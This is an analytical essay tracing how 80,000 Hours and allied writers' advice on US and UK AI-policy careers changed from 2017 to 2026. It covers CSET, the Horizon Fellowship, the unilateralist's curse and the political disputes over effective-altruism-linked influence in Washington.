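This kind of work falls between Brundage's two tracks. CSET's researchers did not make the decisions, but they chose questions that a particular official could act on. They also did not wait for the strategic clarity that Flynn thought most concrete proposals required. The safety standards fit his cautious approach fairly well, since they resemble his recommendation to fund safety research. Immigration is a harder case, because attracting more AI researchers might help the country use AI well or might add to competition with China, and Flynn would have wanted to know which before promoting it.

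CSET's junior research posts, for people with a graduate degree and a couple of years of research experience, were a practical way to address the shortage of mentors. Toner said there were few jobs specifically on AI and security, but also very few people who understood both subjects. She advised learning the basics of machine learning and then learning how national security people think, perhaps through a related field with more openings, such as cybersecurity.

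Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. By November 2025, Toner was CSET's interim executive director, and that month 80,000 Hours called CSET possibly the most influential think tank of its kind.

### The warnings about doing harm

All four guides encouraged people to seek influence and warned that some might use it badly. The warnings changed as the advice moved from research towards government.

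| Source | How a reader might do harm | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage (2017) | Describing AI as a strategic advantage without stressing cooperation, which could feed an arms race; discrediting the field with poor or sensational analysis | Be cautious and discuss plans in detail with experts |
| Flynn (2017) | Winning support for a mistaken policy that is hard to reverse | Hold back most concrete proposals until strategy is clearer |
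| Todd (2021 copy of the priority-path advice) | Making things worse by accident, for example through the unilateralist's curse | Learn, meet people and do research before pushing proposals |
| 80,000 Hours (2023 revision of the 2019 guide) | Pushing for bad policies; worsening a race through government involvement; harming the reputation of effective altruism; mishandling secrets | Be honest and trustworthy, and keep track of where confidential information came from |

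Nick Bostrom and two colleagues gave the unilateralist's curse its name. It arises when several people can each take an action alone and everyone has to live with the result. Even if they all mean well, the person who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts. Suppose that publishing a certain report would be harmful, and that each person who could publish it has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. The chance that somebody publishes is

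*1 − 0.9ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of people. That is 10% for one person, 41% for five and 88% for twenty.

If five people agree to publish only when at least three of them are in favour, the chance of a mistake falls to about 1%. This is a good reason to consult others, as Brundage advised, and the need to do so grows with the field. But the benefit depends on people making different mistakes, and a small group of friends who read the same articles may all make the same one.

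The problem can also work in reverse. If any one of several officials can block a policy, the most pessimistic one decides, and a good policy may fail. Some of the officials who told Bowerman they had stopped harmful policies could have blocked useful ones without finding out.

Bowerman's guide also warned that if an official with ties to effective altruism did something wrong, others in the movement might find it harder to work with the government. An official who was careless with secrets could lose their clearance and the trust of the AI companies, and 80,000 Hours thought people should start practising confidentiality before taking a job.

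Protecting a movement's reputation can conflict with protecting the public when a member's misconduct comes to light. 80,000 Hours partly dealt with this by telling readers to avoid any kind of scheming, and to act out of concern for the long-run future instead of loyalty to a group. That advice also limits how readers should cultivate a rising official, because working hard for a mentor is ordinary ambition but hiding the reasons for it would be scheming.

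A small network can also attract suspicion simply by getting its members into government. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that Matheny had used a little-known law to bring staff into the White House. He and the staff had ties to a non-profit whose funders included a major investor in Anthropic. Some critics called this a conflict of interest, though the accusation is not proof of wrongdoing.

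### What changed from 2017 and 2018

Bowerman wrote mainly for Americans, whereas Brundage had also described ways into British politics and the civil service. Brundage had recommended almost any experience in or around government. The narrower audience let Bowerman give much more specific advice, including which first jobs to avoid and how to compare the rest.

80,000 Hours was less consistent about degrees. Todd put machine learning first in the priority-path advice, but the US guide began its list with law.

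In July 2019, Wiblin told listeners that operations work, a separate priority path since 2018, had become more competitive over the previous year, partly because 80,000 Hours had persuaded so many people to try it. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 113 vacancies related to operations and 70 in AI strategy and governance, a field in which few groups had been hiring two years earlier.

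## What became of the advice after 2019

After 2019, 80,000 Hours kept rewriting its advice on AI policy while politicians took up the subject. It revised Bowerman's US guide in July 2023, replaced it with a new article in November 2025, and added a career review of US government jobs in 2026. A notice at the top of Brundage's 2017 guide now directs readers to newer guides.

### A more cautious summary in 2023

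In the revised US guide, 80,000 Hours quoted President Biden and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who had both spoken that summer about the need to respond to AI. The new summary was more cautious than the one 80,000 Hours had posted on the EA Forum in 2019, even though the government was now paying far more attention to AI, which ought to have strengthened the case for joining it.

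| Point in the summary | 2019 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the expertise is for | Policy on the long-term effects of AI | Policy on the long-term effects "and potentially catastrophic risks" of AI |
| The government as a key actor, races between developers, the value of thoughtful officials | Three separate points | The same three points, almost word for word |
| The gamble | "This is a high-risk, high-reward career option", with "a chance" of little impact | "In some ways, this may be" such an option, with "a significant chance" of little impact |
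| Why it is still worth it | In some scenarios the work is "remarkably important" | Progress "could be extremely important" |
| Capacity | "Room for hundreds of people", in roles that "may one day" lead to the most relevant work | "Potentially room for hundreds of people", in roles that "may" lead to it |
| Non-Americans | Some of the best posts "won't be open to you" | Some of the best posts "may be much harder for you to get" |

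80,000 Hours gave no reason for the new hedges. The body of the guide still contains the calculation that 200 entrants would produce 20 senior officials, so the hedges do not come from a new estimate. Editors may have toned down claims that had been guesses from the start.

The loss of "one day" is easier to explain, because readers in 2019 were preparing for work that hardly existed, while by 2023 dozens of agencies, offices and committees were active on AI. By then 80,000 Hours thought that experience directly related to AI or other new technology might be an advantage, although people could still begin in unrelated jobs.

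The bigger change was in what people were supposed to do with their influence. 80,000 Hours removed the 2019 guide's closing section of questions for further investigation and put a list of six possible aims near the top, such as preventing the release of systems that directly threaten catastrophe, and slowing development if it outruns safety work. It also named areas to work on, including a possible licensing regime for AI. In 2017, Flynn had considered only three recommendations to governments safe. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the best approach remained very uncertain, but it did not explain how anyone had settled the strategic questions that Flynn thought should come first.

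### Five rules and five institutions

Bowerman had started from the most senior posts and worked back to a first job. In *The US AI policy landscape*, the article of November 2025, 80,000 Hours began instead with five rules of thumb for judging any employer:

1. Build career capital first, even in jobs that have nothing to do with AI. An intern in Congress may spend much of the day answering phones but learns how the place works and who matters in it.
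2. Work backwards from the most important issue to the policy that might address it, and then to the people who control that policy.
3. Look for power. Some bodies have legal authority, like the Bureau of Industry and Security over chip exports, and others, like a trusted think tank, can influence those that do.
4. Prepare for "policy windows", the moments when an event suddenly makes change possible.
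5. Choose work that suits you, because a poor fit often leads to burnout.

The fourth rule plays part of the role that critical junctures played in Bowerman's argument, but a policy window is only a time when a measure can pass, whether or not it is hard to reverse, and there have been many. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle* in 1906. Restrictions on cigarette advertising came nine years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. An official can therefore expect to see several windows in a career, even if AI never produces a critical juncture. However, bad ideas can also pass during a window, and people who must act within weeks have little time to tell them from good ones.

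80,000 Hours then gave its best guess at the most useful places to work.

| Institution | Why it matters | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Executive Office of the President | About 2,000 staff help the president direct some three million federal employees, and can respond to a crisis within hours | Short appointments, punishing hours and small budgets |
| Federal departments and agencies | They turn laws and orders into rules, fund research and test AI models | Slow, opaque hiring and a dislike of risk |
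| Congress | It sets the budget and makes the most durable policy, and an able intern can reach an influential job in two or three years | Few bills pass, and almost every job ties a person to one party |
| State governments | They act faster than Congress and have few experts, so one good recruit counts for more | Congress can override state laws |
| Think tanks and advocacy organisations | They supply ideas, and often staff, to new administrations | They are far from the decisions, so their influence is sporadic |

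State governments are the main addition to the later advice. Brundage had seen state jobs mainly as a way to gain experience, with California as a possible exception, and California did turn out to be important. In September 2025, its governor signed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at leading AI companies and requires large developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks. New York followed in January 2026 with the RAISE Act, which 80,000 Hours later added to the article. The advice may soon be outdated, though, because a presidential order of December 2025 set out to weaken state AI laws through lawsuits and conditions on federal money.

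80,000 Hours also replaced some Washington hearsay about credentials with figures. Under Biden, 41% of middle and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in Trump's first term. The figures suggest that an elite degree is worth much less under some presidents than others, which makes it harder to choose a law school years before knowing who will be in office. But they leave out how many Ivy League graduates applied, so they don't show how much the degree itself helped.

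### What 80,000 Hours kept

Much of Bowerman's practical advice survives. In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours still ranked congressional committees above the offices of individual members, political appointments above civil service posts, and almost anything above a low-level job in a federal agency. It still recommended fellowships and told most non-citizens to look elsewhere, though many think tanks will hire them and a few congressional jobs are open to permanent residents.

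The division between research and practice has lasted too. 80,000 Hours has a separate career review on policy research, and its guide *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* split the field into six kinds of work: government, research, industry, advocacy, outside auditing and international coordination. Brundage's four roles cover most of these. The main addition is auditing, in which people outside a company check its systems.

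One of Brundage's own ideas also lasted. In 2017 he suggested that developers might have to accept safety monitoring in return for computing power. By 2025, 80,000 Hours listed much the same bargain, access to the most advanced chips in exchange for strong safety practices, among its examples of policies readers could work on. The examples also included liability rules, whose merits Flynn had once thought unclear. 80,000 Hours said in a footnote that it meant the examples only as illustrations.

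### What it dropped or reversed

The advice changed most clearly on which kind of work is most needed. Brundage and Flynn had both put research first, because there were few good proposals for officials to carry out. In 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas, and gave the opioid epidemic as an example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising until 2022, partly because the laws mainly dealt with prescriptions while illegal fentanyl was driving the increase. That example supports the opposite view almost as well, because officials who carried out the laws perfectly would still have been targeting the wrong drug. Congress needed a better forecast of how the threat would change.

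80,000 Hours also stopped favoring long degrees. Its priority-path text posted in 2021 had put machine learning at a top-ten graduate school first. In 2025, it generally advised people heading for policy against a doctorate, which can take six years or more. It said that readers who expected the most important decisions within three to five years should probably also choose a short or part-time master's over a law degree. The 2026 review is less strict and lists doctorates and law degrees among the useful credentials.

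Subject knowledge has become more valuable. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2026 that jobs showing a real understanding of AI, such as those in industry or technical research, are "often more valuable than a generic policy background". This largely builds on older advice, since Jack Clark had complained in 2019 that companies sent lobbyists to Washington who did not understand the technology. But it undercuts Todd's suggestion that general entry-level policy jobs were the better training. The same 80,000 Hours review rated the ability to build relationships as highly as expertise, so a good engineer who dislikes networking would still struggle.

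80,000 Hours' advice on defence became more reluctant. In 2019, Bowerman said that national security was a large part of AI policy work in the United States. The November 2025 article still named the Defense Department as one of the more promising places to work. The 2026 review, published a few months later, lists the department among the relevant agencies but warns of significant potential for harm there, without specifying the harms. 80,000 Hours said it had not recommended many of the department's jobs.

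Bowerman's 2023 guide still put AI companies at the top of its list. These companies are not among the five institutions listed in 2025, and the 2026 review mentions jobs at AI companies only as one of several ways to establish expertise. The 2025 and 2026 pieces are both about government and the institutions around it, so the difference may reflect their subject more than a change of mind.

Flynn's advice to prepare and wait has almost disappeared. 80,000 Hours observed in 2025 that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), recorded in May, Todd said there was still a huge need for people in policy and government, and that newcomers could get into these roles within a couple of months, even with no background in AI. He also cited surveys in which organisations named operations and communications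 as their main shortages. Operations jobs, which had become competitive by 2019, were once again hard to fill.

Even if someone could get a job in two months, 80,000 Hours still described the path to influence in government as long. Someone who became a congressional intern in the summer of 2026 and rose as fast as 80,000 Hours thought possible would reach an influential post between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Doing a two-year master's degree first would delay that until 2030 or 2031. Todd said in the interview that Clark, by then at Anthropic, put the chance of AI research being automated by the end of 2028 at 60%. If Clark is right, most people who start now will still be junior when it happens, a difficulty the 2017 and 2019 guides also addressed. The new answer is that even junior staff can make a big difference, because decision-makers often defer to whoever understands the subject.

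### Institutions that closed

Some of the places recommended in the early guides no longer exist. The Future of Humanity Institute attributed its closure to growing administrative difficulties within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. A reader who followed the 2018 advice and first spent two years in graduate school would have finished just as the hiring freeze began in 2020.

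The institute's AI governance work continued at GovAI, which became independent, as The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* reports.

80,000 Hours was still recommending the Presidential Management Fellowship in 2023. President Trump ordered the programme's termination on 19 February 2025, according to the Office of Personnel Management, which ran it. Agencies dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, as Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025) reported. The Office of Personnel Management's *Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program* later rescinded the programme's regulations. More than a year after the order, 80,000 Hours still named the fellowship in its 2026 review as a way into White House offices, though it warned in the same review that its specific recommendations would age quickly.

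The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was the department's most prominent office for adopting AI when the US guide first came out. On 1 June 2022, the Pentagon merged it and two other technology teams into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to Breaking Defense's *Say goodbye to JAIC and DDS* (2022). 80,000 Hours listed the new office in its 2023 revision. Because this was a reorganisation, it set careers back much less than the other two closures.

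All three changes support the old advice to build skills and contacts that are useful in many places. They also show its limits, because the dismissed fellows had done what the guides recommended and a single order ended their jobs regardless of their career capital.

### The authors and the people they advised

None of the three men who wrote the named guides is known to have taken a government post afterwards. Brundage spent most of the period at OpenAI, then left for independent research and advocacy. His 2024 advice still focused by default on the research side of the field. Flynn followed his own recommendation of electoral politics, running for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and losing in the Democratic primary. Bowerman became chief executive of 80,000 Hours. Three careers are weak evidence, but these men either did not find the path they described for others an obvious choice for themselves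 or could not complete it.

Helen Toner, whom 80,000 Hours credited with helping to found CSET, continued to work in think tanks. She also sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. She influenced AI through a university centre and a company board, neither of which required the US citizenship she was hoping to obtain.

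The early readers whose names are public did well in research. Ben Garfinkel, whom 80,000 Hours had advised in person, was director of GovAI by 2024. Cullen O'Keefe, the Harvard law student who had planned to earn to give, was first author of *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a proposal for companies to promise in advance to share extremely large profits from AI. Carina Prunkl led a 2021 paper on requiring AI researchers to discuss the broader effects of their work. The Future of Humanity Institute listed both papers among its main publications, along with a 2021 study of the Baruch Plan by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe. The study was one of the historical projects Dafoe had recommended to others in 2018.

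There is much less information about people who entered government. In 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that it had "helped many people transition into policy careers", but did not say how many. Its earlier figures counted changes of plan and advice sessions. The guides do not report how many readers tried the path and gave up, or how many now hold senior posts.

Published accounts of failure are even rarer. The best may be Flynn's admission that he tried disentanglement research and could not do it. Someone who sent fifty applications and then went into consulting has little reason to write about it, and 80,000 Hours has little reason to look for them. Bowerman expected the typical entrant to have little social impact, so these unrecorded outcomes are probably the most common.

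### The dispute over influence in Washington

The movement succeeded in getting some people into government, and this brought it trouble. In 2023, 80,000 Hours added the Horizon Fellowship to the US guide's second-ranked route. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people who know about technology, finds them temporary jobs in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, is among the people thanked in the US guide. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first funding and was also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. It was therefore paying for both the advice to enter government and some of the jobs through which people entered.

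In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. By the time the article appeared, more than a dozen fellows were at work. Three senators leading work on AI legislation with Schumer each had a fellow covering AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND over $15 million in 2023 for research on AI and biological risks.

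The critics had different complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also argued that licensing advanced AI would protect the few companies able to meet the requirements, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy or its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on subjects in which their funder had a stake. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

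Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or choose the offices fellows joined. He saw it as a substitute for the permanent experts the government should employ. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that rules aimed at the most powerful models would fall hardest on large companies and so help smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to give any profits from his Anthropic investment to charity. CSET said it chose its own research and recommendations, RAND said its rules stopped funders from influencing its findings, and the Center for a New American Security said it took no institutional positions.

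Some evidence weakens these replies. Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though applicants did not need to hold any particular worldview. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, told other policy groups that he had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the groups to keep the plan off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not final. Other evidence weakens the critics' case. Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners", so one of the companies that were supposed to benefit did not want the policy.

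In July 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, questioned how federal agencies were staffing their AI work (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*). The White House said that agencies had completed more than 100 tasks from Biden's executive order on AI, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that they had filled the gap through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and non-profits lend staff to the government. Agencies did not have to report these loans to the Office of Personnel Management. He asked four agencies for records, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) also reported, and complained that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council and two departments.

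Cruz's request for information was reasonable, but he also concluded that large technology companies were shaping AI policy from the inside. His examples were individual donors, Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A donor with shares in an AI company has an interest in the rules, but that is different from the company placing its own staff.

Cruz wrote to RAND in September to ask what part it had played in drafting the executive order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). In November he asked the Justice Department whether GovAI, which is based in Britain, should have registered as a foreign agent. In that letter, reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he named Garfinkel as GovAI's director and objected to its comments on federal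 proposals, its meetings with policymakers and a conference it was holding with the British government's AI Safety Institute. GovAI said it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*.

Cruz also accused GovAI of focusing on left-wing social policy, because it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Raji had complained that the same network neglected present-day social harms. Cruz and Raji can hardly both be right about the network's priorities, but both could be right that outsiders knew too little about who was paying whom.

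A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited fellows too. One fellow had supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, another had studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, and both received offers to stay in government. Horizon repeated that host offices direct the fellows' work. A person close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and of export controls.

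The most detailed case is that of Ben Buchanan, an academic at CSET who had advised Bowerman on the US guide. According to documents obtained by the Washington Examiner, he was among the staff whom Matheny brought into the Biden White House under the 1970 law. He helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic later urged Trump to keep. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The documents partly support him. Georgetown continued to pay his salary, but the federal government repaid it every month, so a donor was not paying his wages. The newspaper also cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them.

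Buchanan's career strongly supports Bowerman's claim that a specialist can have a large effect in government. It is weaker evidence that the effect lasts, because the Trump administration rolled back the broad chip controls in 2025. Flynn feared that early policies would be hard to reverse. That may be true of laws, but a new president can undo an executive rule within months.

In 2026, 80,000 Hours put tying AI safety to one political camp first on its list of ways readers might do accidental harm. It told them that even a past donation could shut them out of jobs under the other party. In 2019, Bowerman had mostly worried that one person's misconduct would damage the movement's reputation. The dispute of 2023 and 2024 showed that a network could attract hostility even when its members had followed the rules.

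### How much the guides can take credit for

Very little of this record can be credited to the guides, because the people who shaped policy most visibly already knew that it mattered. The US guide thanks Buchanan, Toner and Zwetsloot, so they were sources of its advice and already in the field. Matheny had run a federal research agency before he founded CSET.

Others would probably have gone into policy anyway, since many of the guides' readers already cared about AI. Funding also helped, as Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and paid for Horizon's first jobs. Public interest in AI also grew greatly, which would have drawn people into policy even if Brundage, Flynn and Bowerman had written nothing.

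Separating these causes would require a comparison group, and nobody set one up. In September 2017, 80,000 Hours coached 41 of 225 applicants, but comparing them with the rest would be misleading because it coached those it thought most promising. A fair test would have required choosing at random among equally promising people and following both groups for years.

Even that test might have settled little. Suppose 12 of the 41 people who were coached ended up in policy, compared with 8 of 41 similar people who weren't. Coaching would then account for about 4 of the 12 careers, but with groups this small, chance alone could easily produce that gap. The test would also be useless for measuring influence, since perhaps one of the 82 people would ever reach a post like Buchanan's.

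Garfinkel's switch from quantum cryptography to AI is the closest thing to a documented effect, but a conversation and some introductions prompted it in 2016, before any of the guides existed.
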